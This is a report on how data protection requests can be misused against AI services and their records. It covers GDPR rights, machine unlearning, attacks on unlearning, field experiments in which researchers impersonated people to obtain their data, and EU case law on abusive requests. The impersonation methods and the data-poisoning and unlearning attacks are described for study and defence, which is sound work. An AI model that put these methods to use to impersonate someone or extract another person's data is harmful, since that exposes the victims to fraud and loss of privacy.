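# Abuse of access, erasure and objection requests against AI systems and their records

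## What the rights allow and how a request could be misused

Data protection law lets people find out what organisations hold about them and, in some circumstances, make those organisations delete it or stop using it. The best-known such law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Companies that build and run AI systems also receive these requests, and people can misuse them to get rid of incriminating records, obtain a stranger's data or damage a model. How well this works depends on what the company must do in response and where in the system the data is.

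### Access, erasure and objection

Under the GDPR, the *data subject* is the person that personal data is about, and the *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use that data. Chapter III of the regulation, *Rights of the data subject*, sets out what data subjects can demand of controllers.

Under Article 15, a data subject can make an *access request* to ask whether the controller is processing data about them. If it is, they can get a copy of the data, along with the purposes of the processing, the recipients, the planned storage period and any available information on where the data came from. If a computer alone makes decisions that seriously affect the person, the controller must also explain the logic involved. The copy must not harm other people's rights, which matters for chat logs and other records in which several people appear.

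An *erasure request* under Article 17 needs at least one of the listed grounds. For example, the controller may no longer need the data for its original purpose, the person may have withdrawn the consent on which the use depended, or the use may have been unlawful all along. Article 17(3) exempts some data, including data that the controller needs to meet a legal obligation or fight a legal claim. If the controller does erase data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

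An *objection* under Article 21 is a demand that the controller stop a particular use of personal data. A person can object when the controller relies on a public task or its own "legitimate interests", rather than on consent or a contract, and must give a reason based on their own situation. The controller then has to stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds. Objection matters for AI because developers often cite legitimate interests when they train models on personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepts that basis in some cases, as its *Digital Omnibus* statement of February 2026 confirms.

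California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents roughly equivalent rights to know what a business has collected about them, to have it deleted, and to opt out of its sale or sharing. The opt-out right is narrower than the right to object under Article 21.

Article 12 sets the procedure for all these GDPR requests. The controller must tell the person what it has done within one month of receiving the request. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the person about the delay and give reasons within the first month. If it refuses a request, it must also give reasons within a month. Under Article 12(5), the controller must handle requests free of charge unless they are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because they are repetitive. It may then charge a reasonable fee or refuse, but it must prove that the requests meet that standard.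 According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Clarity on 'excessive' requests for data*, EU judges have held that a person cannot be required to give reasons for an access request, although a court may still examine the intention behind it.

These rules make a busy controller more likely to comply with a request. To refuse, it must gather evidence within weeks about a person it may know only from an email address, and a wrongful refusal can lead to a claim for compensation. It may demand proof of identity only where it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. Complying takes staff time, but if the request was false, someone else suffers the greater harm.

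### Where personal data sits in an AI service

Most of the GDPR is written in a way that suits a database, where each person has a row that the controller can copy or delete. Only some parts of an AI service work this way.

*Training data* is the text, images or records from which developers build a model. Much of a chatbot's training data comes from the public web, so it includes information about people who have never used the service. An access or erasure request can cover the stored files, but the developer may decline if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person in them. An objection can keep the person's data out of the next training run. None of these requests changes a model that the developer has already trained.

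A large language model consists of billions of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no separate record of a person that a developer could copy or delete, but traces of individual records survive in them. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that recover information about training data from finished models. Regulators and lawyers disagree about when weights count as personal data, and therefore about whether a request applies to them. If it does, the developer has to retrain or alter the model.

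That difficulty has already affected legislation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included an unconditional right to object to the use of personal data in developing AI. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an internal note from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, records concerns that such a right could be hard to implement for technical reasons. The text that the member states approved in October 2026 refers to the existing Article 21 right, according to *AI* (2026), a protest by the Austrian campaign group noyb, which does not consider this a real safeguard.

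*Logs* are the easiest part to search because their entries usually include an account identifier. Conversation logs record what users typed and what the system produced. System logs record events such as sign-ins, safety alerts and the actions of an AI agent. Access and erasure requests cover entries in both that relate to the requester. Logs also make up most of an *audit trail*, the logs and documents that others can later use to reconstruct what a system or its users did. Erasing logs on request may therefore remove evidence along with private information.

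Many services pass a model's response through an *output filter* before the user sees it. An operator who cannot remove a name from the model's weights can add it to a list and block any response that contains it. This leaves the name in the model and creates a new record about the person. An access request should cover that entry, but an erasure request that removed it would allow the name to appear in responses again.

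### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Suppose a bank trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on the records of 1,000 past borrowers to predict who will repay. If one borrower withdraws their record, that record is the *forget set* and the other 999 are the *retain set*. *Exact retraining* means replacing the classifier with one trained from scratch on the retain set. The withdrawn record cannot influence the new classifier, so researchers judge other unlearning methods against exact retraining.

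Liu, Xiong and colleagues give a formal version. Write *A* for the training procedure, *D* for the 1,000 records and *F* for the forget set. An unlearning procedure *U* starts from the original model *A*(*D*) and should satisfy

*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ≈ *A*(*D* ∖ *F*)

where *D* ∖ *F* is the retain set. The sign ≈ compares probability distributions over models, because training involves chance: two runs on the same 999 records, with different random starting weights, end in slightly different classifiers. Unlearning succeeds if nobody could tell from the resulting model whether the bank had retrained or taken the shortcut.

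The bank can retrain its model in minutes, but one training run for a large language model may take months and cost many millions of dollars, so developers look for faster, less expensive methods. One method, SISA, splits the training set into separate groups, trains a sub-model on each and combines their predictions. If the bank used ten groups of 100, it could remove one record by retraining only one sub-model on the other 99 records in its group. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) classifies techniques that retrain on a limited part of the data as exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning shifts the existing weights towards the values that retraining would have produced, which is faster but makes the removal less accurate.

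When an outsider's request leads a developer to change the model itself, anyone who can query the model before and after the change can compare the two versions, and the differences may reveal what the developer removed.

### Aims and requesters

People who misuse a request may want to destroy records, extract data or disrupt a model. An erasure request can be used to destroy an audit trail or another person's account history. Data can be extracted when the reply to an access request goes to the wrong person or, more subtly, when an attacker works out from a model's changed behaviour whose data it once contained. Disruption can mean lower accuracy, a chosen error on particular inputs, or a large bill for retraining. Liu, Xiong and colleagues sort attacks on unlearning into information-stealing and model-breaking, which correspond to extraction and disruption. Their scheme has no category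 for destroyed records because it deals with models, not operators' logs.

The aim alone does not tell a controller which defence will work. For that it needs to know who is asking.

An *impostor* makes a request in another person's name without authority. A good identity check stops most impostors, but it doesn't stop a genuine person who submits altered or planted data. That person might ask a developer to unlearn a record that differs slightly from the one in the training set, so that the correction changes the weights in a harmful way. Or they might contribute bad data at the start, which is called *poisoning*, and request its removal later as part of the attack. Liu, Ye and colleagues separate the roles of contributing data, requesting unlearning and querying the model, and observe that an attacker who holds more of these roles is generally stronger. They also mention a defence, which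 is to confirm that the data in the request exists in the training set. This should catch an altered record but not a planted one, because the planted record is in the training set.

Some requesters give their real identity and ask about their own data, but want something besides privacy, such as evidence for a lawsuit, compensation, leverage over an employer, or the erasure of records of their own misconduct. The controller has no false statement to detect, so whether such a request is an abuse is a question of law and policy.

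### When a genuine request counts as abuse

Six Uber drivers asked the company for their personal data and for information on how its systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. They wanted to understand how software was managing them, and what they obtained became important to their legal claims. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims by the drivers in 2023, as Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. By contrast, in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, sent an access request thirteen days later, and claimed €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician alleged that he did this systematically, to provoke infringements and collect the money.

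The Court of Justice held that even a first request can be "excessive" in exceptional cases. The controller must show that the request, while formally correct, did not serve the purpose of the right, and that the person intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining it. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether the newsletter subscriber had done so.

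The judgment fits a narrow reading of abuse better than a wide one. The judges counted the ability to sue for damage among the things that access is meant to make possible, and the example of abuse in their final ruling is the artificial creation of a claim, which the drivers did not do. One passage, taken alone, could support the wider reading. The judges wrote that a finding of abusive intention may follow where someone makes a request for a purpose other than learning about the processing and checking that it is lawful. That could catch an employee who wants documents for a dismissal case.

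The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would let controllers refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A controller would need only reasonable grounds for believing this, according to *Blocking Bad-Faith DSARs* (data subject access requests), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A legal commentary on Mondaq is more cautious about the effect, since the request would still have to amount to an abuse.

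Employers want clearer limits on requests. In its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026), the German employers' association BDA complains that companies could once reject requests whose purposes were evidently unrelated to data protection, and that EU case law ended this and left them with more work and less certainty. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the amendments would let controllers refuse, delay or charge for requests merely by claiming abuse. The European Trade Union Institute applied the amendments to four past workplace cases, including the Uber and Ola litigation, and concluded that workers would have found it harder to get the information they needed. The EDPB supports clearer rules on abuse but opposes including a purpose other than data protection in the definition.

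The objection to a purpose test is strong because requesters' motives are usually mixed and the controller judging them is often their opponent in the dispute. A driver who asks how an algorithm set their pay is both checking how their data was used and collecting evidence. A test that disqualified requests made to collect evidence would let a company withhold records because they might be used against it.

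The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, when the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two will then negotiate. The current Article 12(5) applies until those negotiations finish.

### What the evidence can show

One kind of evidence on misuse comes from experiments in which researchers sent access requests in other people's names to real organisations and counted how many handed over the data. These experiments don't measure how many criminals try the same thing, and a chatbot developer may handle requests quite differently from an airline or a retailer.

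Court judgments describe real conduct, but only in disputes that reached a judge. Regulators' complaint totals cover more cases in less detail, and a complaint about an unanswered request does not show whether the request was made in good faith. Legal analysis can establish which records a controller may delete or must keep, but only a case report can establish that a controller deleted evidence, and a quiet deletion leaves little to report. Observers of deployed AI services can send requests and see the responses, but they usually cannot see what happened to the model's weights.

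Laboratory attacks give the most detailed results but need the most careful interpretation. Researchers who train their own model can show that a particular deletion request ruins it. But they also decide how much the attacker knows, and they commonly assume that the operator unlearns data automatically on request, which a commercial service may not do. A mathematical proof avoids the problem of sampling because it holds for every model that meets its conditions. Those conditions often describe simple models, such as linear regression, and exclude large neural networks.

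## Field experiments: access requests sent in someone else's name

In most field experiments on access requests, a volunteer, often one of the researchers, lets colleagues send requests in their name. The best-known test is *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019), presented at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas.

### One victim, 150 organisations

James Pavur, then a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote to 150 organisations in the name of his fiancée, Casey Knerr, a security consultant. She consented at every stage but took no part in the correspondence. Pavur began with only what a stranger could find or guess (her full name, phone number and some email addresses) and wrote from a new email account in her name. He picked well-known organisations in sectors such as travel and retail without knowing which of them held data about her, and used a short program to send them all the same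 letter.

Pavur and Knerr ruled out forged identity documents and false sworn statements. When an organisation asked for weaker proof, such as a postmarked envelope, Knerr sometimes supplied a genuine one to show what a faker would have received. Pavur could reuse anything he learned. He sent the letters in two waves of 75 and added details from the first wave to the second. Pavur told the conference that the attack took him minutes but created days or weeks of work for the organisations, according to PortSwigger's *Turning the EU's data protection regulation against itself* (2019).

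Of the organisations he contacted, 72% handled the request, 23% ignored it and 5% replied that the GDPR did not bind them. Only 83 turned out to hold data about Knerr. Pavur, in the slides for *GDPArrrrr*, gives their responses:

| What the organisation did | Share of the 83 |
|---|---|
| Asked for strong proof, such as a login or an email from the registered address | 39% |
| Sent the data without checking who was asking | 24% |
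| Accepted weak proof, such as a signed statement | 16% |
| Ignored the request | 13% |
| Said it held no data, though it did | 5% |
| Deleted her account | 3% |

The 24% of organisations (about 20) that sent data to the false address are the firmest evidence of failure. The 16% figure depends partly on the researchers' judgement that an attacker could easily have stolen or faked the proof. The organisations in the last row misread the access request as an erasure request and erased the records without further checks, so an impostor can also destroy records, even by accident.

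Pavur counted 77 items of information that the organisations released and the pair had not started with, treating each type of information from each organisation as one item. They rated 19 as low in sensitivity, such as advertising profiles, and 48 as medium, including phone numbers and a record of several years of rail journeys. The other ten were more serious. An education company sent Knerr's full US Social Security number without any check, and several organisations sent parts of her payment card number. A threat intelligence firm that she had never heard of, which collects stolen credentials to warn its clients, released old passwords of hers that still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including an online bank.

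From small disclosures, Pavur learned ten digits of the card number, its expiry date, the issuing bank and the postcode. These might not have been enough to buy anything, but combined with a list of recent purchases they could have made a call from a fake bank employee convincing. He could also quote disclosed previous home addresses as identifying details in later requests.

About two thirds of the organisations that responded revealed whether Knerr was a customer, and online dating services were among them. An organisation could reveal this even if it released no data.

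Non-profits and companies with 100 to 1,000 employees accounted for around 70% of the mishandled requests. The largest companies tended to do well, and the smallest tended not to reply. Pavur and Knerr suggest that medium-sized organisations know enough about the GDPR to worry about it but have spent little on complying. They warn that their sample is too small to settle the point.

### The features of the law that helped

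Pavur attributes the results to four features of the GDPR: fear, pressure, ambiguity and humanity.

Pavur and Knerr argue that fear of fines, which can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is greater, can make complying with a doubtful request look like the safer choice. The one-month deadline adds pressure. Pavur and Knerr deliberately made their request broad, expecting that staff who had to search many systems would pay less attention to who was asking.

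A recital in the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, tells controllers to use "all reasonable measures" to verify a requester's identity but doesn't list any. An impostor can therefore argue about what is reasonable, usually with a person who can make exceptions. A British rail operator first asked for a copy of Knerr's passport, then settled for a postmarked envelope. An online gaming company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue first asked for a login, then sent the data without one.

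The experiment cannot show how much each feature contributed, because every organisation received the same letter. *From Shield to Sword* (Gladis, Salge and colleagues, 2026) provides better support, with a larger test in Germany and interviews with 21 data protection officers, the staff or contractors responsible for an organisation's compliance. All the officers assumed by default that an access request was genuine. An airline's officer asked for more proof only if there were "signs that something is not quite right". Several found it hard to combine strict checks with the duty to make people's rights easy to exercise, and many struggled to gather scattered data within the deadline.

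### What other researchers found

Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues at Hasselt University in Belgium ran a more aggressive test than Pavur at about the same time, described in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR 'Right of Access'* (2019). They impersonated two of the paper's co-authors to 55 organisations that held data about them. Unlike Pavur, they also sent altered images of identity cards and disguised the sender's address, and they tried to talk staff out of their usual checks.

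Fifteen of the 55 organisations released the data to the impostor, which included financial transactions, browsing histories and timestamped locations. All 15 were among the 41 where a person handled the request. The other 14 accepted requests only from customers who had logged in. Eight of the 15 released the data because of the altered card. The impostor persuaded staff at eight of the 41 to break their standard procedure. One financial company sent the data to the real customer, online and by post, but then agreed by email to change the customer's records at the impostor's request.

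Four out of five financial companies released data, whereas Pavur and Knerr found banks and airlines less vulnerable than average. Both studies tested too few companies in each sector to show much about banks in general.

The Hasselt researchers told every vulnerable organisation what had gone wrong and how to fix it, then ran a second test two years later. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (Di Martino, Meers and colleagues, 2022) reports requests to 40 of the original organisations, leaving out 14 that relied on logins and one that had gone bankrupt. This time the researchers impersonated five university employees and began with a registered letter. Seventeen organisations released data, compared with 15 in the first test. Eight of the 17 had also released data the first time. Of the other nine, six had been safe in the first test and three had not replied.

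The rise from 15 to 17 doesn't show that checks got worse, because the researchers had changed the victims and the way they sent the requests, and wrote to the organisations during the pandemic, when many staff worked from home. The eight repeat failures are more informative because those organisations had received specific advice. Six of the nine organisations that had promised in 2019 to take the suggestions into account were still vulnerable.

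The German study is the largest test of how attackers build on small disclosures. Gladis and colleagues gave six people with no experience of such attacks the names and workplaces of three strangers who had volunteered as victims: a professor with a detailed public CV, a research associate of average caution, and a cybersecurity specialist who used pseudonyms and random passwords. The attackers spent a week searching public sources, then wrote 718 requests in three rounds of about a month each. To keep the test legal, the volunteers owned the false email accounts and sent the requests themselves. The attackers could not forge documents or make phone calls.

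After two rounds, the attackers had the bank account numbers of all three volunteers. The specialist's caution only slowed them. They needed three rounds to learn slightly more about the specialist than they had learned about the professor from public sources at the start. The key disclosure came from a local energy provider, which sent the specialist's home address, personal email address, bank details and electricity bills. None of the contact details in the request matched the provider's records, so it can only have relied on the name. A games retailer added the attackers' email address to the specialist's customer account.

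Some disclosures happened even though the organisations followed the law. The GDPR obliges a controller to answer even when it holds nothing about the requester. If an attacker writes to every airline in a country and all but one correctly reply that they hold no data, the victim is probably a customer of the remaining airline, and the attacker knows where to try next.

| Test | People impersonated | Organisations or requests | Altered identity cards | Result |
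|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavur and Knerr | 1 | 150 organisations, 83 holding data | No | 24% of the 83 released data unchecked |
| Di Martino and colleagues, first test | 2 | 55 organisations | Yes | 15 released data |
| Di Martino and colleagues, second test | 5 | 40 of the same organisations | Yes | 17 released data |
| Gladis and colleagues | 3 | 718 requests | No | Bank details of all three within two rounds |

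The percentages are not directly comparable. Pavur and Knerr's 24% excludes organisations with no data about the victim, while the Belgian tests used organisations chosen because they had some. The second Belgian test also excluded the login-only services that had not disclosed data in the first, so its 17 out of 40 should be compared with 15 out of 41, not 15 out of 55. Still, every team obtained sensitive data with limited resources, and organisations varied widely in what they accepted as proof.

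Bufalieri and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat*, examined more than 300 controllers and found that almost every one had a slightly different procedure. To avoid exposing a real person, they filled an invented customer's account with realistic data. *GDPiRated* (2019) covered requests by letter as well as email. In their 2022 comparison of earlier work, Di Martino and colleagues note that organisations used even less safe checks for letters.

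### Too little proof and too much

In *Security Analysis of Subject Access Request Procedures*, Boniface, Fouad and colleagues (2019) give reasons against an obvious response to impersonation, which is to demand an identity document from everyone. They read the advice on the websites of 28 national data protection regulators and studied the procedures of the 50 most visited websites and 30 companies that track people across the web, but they did not impersonate anyone.

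Four regulators, in Belgium, Bulgaria, Ireland and Spain, advised requesters to send a copy of an official identity document by default. Boniface and colleagues found no regulator that told controllers how to verify a requester. Seven websites asked for identity documents, mostly by email, which others might intercept. Eight tracking companies asked for extra personal details, such as a name or an identity card, although they knew people only by a cookie, a small file that identifies a browser, and an identity card cannot show who owns a cookie. One of these companies said it would keep the details for up to ten years.

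Boniface and colleagues call this an abusive identity check because the controller learns more about the person without becoming any surer that the request is genuine. The Belgian tests showed that such a check also often fails to stop an impostor, since staff usually see only an image of the card with much of it blacked out and have no tool for detecting alterations. AI has since made convincing images easier to produce, and the UK regulator has warned about AI-forged documents. Two officers told the Hasselt team that the Belgian regulator later dropped its advice to ask for a copy of the card.

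The safer procedures rely on something the controller already knows. Google and Facebook let users download their data after logging in, which Boniface and colleagues rate as best practice, and the results from the 14 login-only organisations in Belgium support that rating. If the person has no account, the Hasselt team recommends sending a code to a registered email address or calling a registered phone number.

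### How far the results reach

None of the tests used a random sample of organisations or people. Pavur and Knerr used one victim, whom the attacker knew well, and chose mostly organisations that do business in Britain and the United States. Their paper did not go through academic peer review, and Di Martino and colleagues criticise it for choosing organisations without a clear method. The victims in the other tests were mostly academics in Belgium and Germany.

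The evidence is also old. The German study appeared in February 2026, but its requests went out between November 2020 and February 2021, and the Belgian retest ended in April 2021. There appears to be no published replication with requests sent in 2024 or later. Organisations have had years to improve, but the Belgian retest gives little reason to assume they did so unprompted.

Gladis and colleagues thought large-scale attacks would be difficult because someone had to read hundreds of unstructured replies and pick out the useful details. They expected AI to take over parts of this work, and language models can now do it cheaply.

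There is much less evidence about real impostors. The Hasselt team asked three data protection officers whether they had seen abuse. One described someone who repeatedly made requests using another person's email address, and a divorcing partner who tried to obtain the other's data. The other two had found no abuse, although one said that some requesters stopped replying when asked for proof. Those requesters may have been impostors who gave up or genuine customers who lost patience.

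### Why conversation histories raise the stakes

None of these researchers reports testing an AI chatbot developer, so the failure rates they found cannot be applied to one, but the results show where to look for weak points.

A successful request to a chatbot service could reveal far more than most of the replies to Pavur's letters did. A hotel chain has records of where a customer slept, but a long conversation history may contain the customer's medical questions, drafts of work documents and arguments with a partner, in the customer's own words. It may also mention the dates, addresses and purchases that other organisations accept as proof of identity, which would help an impostor with the next request. Even confirming that someone has an account could be sensitive if the service offers companionship or mental health support, as it was with the dating services.

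A service that holds these histories under user accounts can require a login, which the Belgian evidence suggests is the best protection available. The danger comes from exceptions, such as when a user has lost access to an account or a request arrives by letter. In the second Belgian test, five organisations that had earlier relied on the registered email address sent the data to the false address instead. Another asked for a login, and when the researchers cancelled the request because they could not provide one, it offered to send the data anyway.

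Requests about training data are harder to check, because the people in it may never have opened an account with the developer. The developer then holds information about someone it has never dealt with and has few facts for checking a stranger's claim to be that person, much like the threat intelligence firm that held Knerr's passwords.

A login also gives little protection against someone in the same household. A spouse or sibling may know the password, or have access to the victim's inbox and phone. They don't need a forged document, and may be more interested in the victim's private conversations than a criminal would be.

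## Court cases and complaint figures: genuine requesters with other motives

Identity checks cannot stop people who are who they say they are but want something besides privacy, and some organisations refuse their requests as abusive. European judges have accepted in principle that a request can be abusive if the person makes it to manufacture a compensation claim. They have rejected the abuse argument in cases involving a patient who wanted to bring a claim against a dentist and drivers in dispute with ride-hailing companies.

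### A newsletter, an access request and a claim for €1,000

In *Brillen Rottler*, a man living in Austria signed up in 2023, through its website, for the newsletter of a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany. He sent the optician an access request thirteen days later. When it refused, he repeated the request and demanded at least €1,000 for non-material damage (harm other than financial loss). The optician then asked a court to declare that it owed him nothing. It cited public reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters as evidence of a systematic scheme, while he maintained that his request was legitimate.

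The Arnsberg court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether a first request could be "excessive" under Article 12(5), and whether a refusal could entitle the man to damages. The CJEU answered on 19 March 2026.

The optician had refused the first request. Article 12(5) mentions repetition, but the judges treated it as only one example of what makes requests excessive. The number of requests therefore does not settle whether there has been an abuse of rights, and a court has to look at their quality, as the CJEU's *Monthly case law digest March 2026* (2026) puts it. Abuse depends on the intention behind a request that is correct on its face.

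The controller must prove that intention, and the judges read Article 12(5) narrowly because it is an exception to the duty to help people exercise their rights. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026), lists circumstances that matter: whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon the request followed and how the person behaved.

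Each of these circumstances proves little by itself. Almost everyone who subscribes to a newsletter does so voluntarily, and someone who asks for their data two weeks later may regret signing up. A pattern across many companies is stronger evidence. The judges held that a controller may rely on publicly available information that the person has sent many requests to different controllers and then claimed compensation, but they did not hold that this information is sufficient on its own. A blog article may be wrong, and a person who has complained about twenty companies may have had good reason each time.

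Lawyers commenting on the ruling expect few controllers to succeed. datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive* calls the threshold strict and hard to meet in practice. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive?* gives more weight to intent than to the number of requests.

The judges' ruling on damages helped both sides. They held that Article 82 of the GDPR, which compensates people harmed by an infringement, covers a mere failure to answer a request. This had been unclear because a company that ignores a letter is not processing any data. E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* stresses that a breach of the right of access can be enough to support a claim. The damage can be a loss of control over one's data or uncertainty about whether a company is using it. But the person must show that they suffered this damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its main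 cause, for example if they lost control of their data by handing it over only to set up a claim.

A controller that suspects a scheme can therefore refuse the request if it can prove the intention, and if that fails, it can still dispute the damage in court. However, a wrongful refusal is itself an infringement, so an organisation with a suspicion but no evidence is usually safer answering. Answering on time also defeats the scheme, because the subscriber's claim depended on the optician's refusal.

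The same reasoning is hard to apply to an AI service. Someone who opens a chatbot account, types a few messages and asks for their data two weeks later looks like the newsletter subscriber, but so does a journalist or researcher who wants to see what the company stores. A history of compensation claims would distinguish them, but the developer may have no way of finding one. The argument is even weaker for training data collected from the web. The requester did not give that data to the developer, so it would be hard to show that they provided it to create a claim.

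### Why wanting to sue is not an abuse

The Court of Justice considered a requester with another purpose in *FT v DW* (C-307/22), decided in October 2023. A patient in Germany suspected that a dentist had made mistakes and asked for a copy of their medical records. The dentist wanted the patient to pay for the copy, as German civil law allowed. The preamble to the GDPR describes access as a way for people to learn how others use their data and check that the use is lawful, but the patient had a different purpose. The court held that the dentist still had to supply a first copy free of charge. Requesters need not give a reason, and they do not lose the right if their reason is unrelated to data protection.

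The two rulings differ because the claims arose at different points. One protects a patient who was preparing a claim that, if it existed, arose during the dental treatment, before any request. The other lets an optician refuse a subscriber who was allegedly preparing a claim too, but his could arise only from the access request, and only if the optician handled it badly.

The Court's own summaries of *Brillen Rottler* describe abuse differently. The press release's heading refers to requests made for the "sole purpose" of claiming compensation afterwards. The monthly digest describes a request made "for another purpose, such as" artificially creating the conditions for an advantage. This leaves more room for the wider reading of abuse, but that reading would be hard to reconcile with *FT v DW*. Neither summary is binding, and DLA Piper's *CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive*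 (2026) takes the narrower view that the decisive question is whether the person meant to engineer a compensation claim.

On that view, someone who believes a chatbot gave them dangerous advice and asks the developer for the conversation logs in order to sue is in the patient's position. The alleged harm came before the request, and the logs may be the best evidence of it.

Requests used as leverage are harder to classify. Suppose a dismissed employee sends a very broad request and offers to drop it if the employer improves the settlement. The dispute is real and, like the patient's, began before the request, but the employee is using the burden of answering to bargain. Neither ruling decides this case. The offer to withdraw would be good evidence that the employee does not much want the data, but the breadth of the request would be weak evidence, since the employee cannot know in advance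 which files matter.

### What the drivers found out

Drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain, asked for their data with support from campaigners and a trade union. Both companies argued that the drivers were abusing an individual right by using it to collect material for a collective dispute. The Amsterdam district court rejected this argument in 2021, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour.

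Uber had deactivated one group of drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The appeal judges found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions applied and Uber had to explain how it had made the decisions. When Uber did not fully comply, a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Ola had to disclose more about how its software profiled drivers, including a score for the probability of fraud.

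The drivers had mixed motives. They wanted their accounts back, better pay and a stronger position against the companies. They also wanted to know whether software was making decisions about them and whether that was lawful, which is the purpose the GDPR describes.

The European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposed amendments would have made such information harder to obtain. That is a judgement about how companies and courts would have behaved under a law that did not exist, so it cannot show that the drivers would have lost. But the companies did argue that the requests were abusive, and lost, under a text that does not mention a requester's purposes. They would have had a stronger argument if Article 12(5) had included a purpose test.

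The institute's four cases, in which workers uncovered something, are not typical, and neither is one serial claimant. The four cases show that a restriction would affect people with serious grievances, but not how many.

### The proposed change to Article 12(5)

The purpose test that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would add an example of an excessive access request to Article 12(5). According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*, the existing standard, "manifestly unfounded or excessive", has traditionally been a very high bar, and an accompanying recital is meant to lower that bar by requiring controllers to establish abuse only to a "reasonable level".

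The recital's examples include someone who tries to provoke a refusal in order to claim compensation, someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and someone who makes a request only to harm the controller. It also treats overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive. Unlike the other examples, this one does not depend on bad intent, and it would cover many people who don't know what an organisation holds about them.

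| | Current Article 12(5), with the 2026 ruling | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When a first access request is abusive | The person intends to create an advantage artificially, such as a compensation claim | The person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data |
| What the controller must prove | Abusive intention, in light of all the circumstances | Reasonable grounds for believing the request is excessive |
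| Very broad requests | The controller may ask the person to be more specific | The recital treats them as excessive |
| Requests affected | Access, erasure, objection and the other rights | Access only |

The ruling in *Brillen Rottler* came four months after the proposal and already covers the newsletter scheme. The Commission's text would add a wider notion of abuse and a lower standard of proof, and both would matter most for people with mixed motives. On records, the last row of the table shows that the existing rule on excessive requests covers erasure, so a controller could try to use the Court's reasoning against someone who wants to delete evidence, but the proposed addition would not help the controller further.

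The member states took eleven months to agree on their own version. Their officials worked through five compromise texts between January and June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the first text because it appeared to drop several changes to the core of the GDPR, including a new definition of personal data and a rewritten rule on automated decisions. By June the draft still amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. It was then dropped from the agenda of the member states' ambassadors for lack of support, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*. Ireland became responsible for the draft when it took over the Council's presidency in July.

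The Irish presidency secured agreement on 21 October 2026 on a 179-page text, ST 14756/26. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany's known objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Coverage of the deal dealt mainly with cookies, the definition of personal data and AI training, as in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and much less with the right of access.

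In March 2026 the heads of government called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year. Parliament's position is not due until February 2027, so this package will miss that deadline.

Like the BDA, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) wants the law to go further. Its *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* accuses the Council of retreating from simplification of the GDPR in general. Employers' strongest argument about access requests is cost. An employer may have to search years of email and remove other people's details from every message, while the person asking pays nothing.

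*Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks legislators to reject the restrictions on access altogether. EDRi also objects that controllers could refuse requests by presuming that the person already knows the information. The EU's data protection authorities take a middle position, supporting clearer rules on abuse but not a purpose test.

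The authorities have the stronger argument. A rule aimed at people who manufacture claims, or who make requests only to cause harm, would cover the conduct that businesses can document. A purpose test would also cover the patient and the drivers. The lower standard of proof would make this worse, because the controller decides first and a requester who disagrees must go to a regulator or a court. A dismissed worker may not have time for that.

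### Requests drafted with AI

Generative AI has made it much easier to write a formal request. The law firm Osborne Clarke's employment newsletter, *GDPR for HR* (2025), describes an "explosion" of AI-generated access requests and links AI tools to their rapid increase. *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests* (Judge-Raza and Parsons, 2026) cites organisations' reports of a meaningful rise in the volume and complexity of requests but gives no figures. Law firms hear from clients who are struggling with requests, and seldom from organisations that answer them easily.

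The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on these requests on 11 November 2026. The guidance covers the same right of access as in the EU, because the UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving. However, recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice do not bind British judges.

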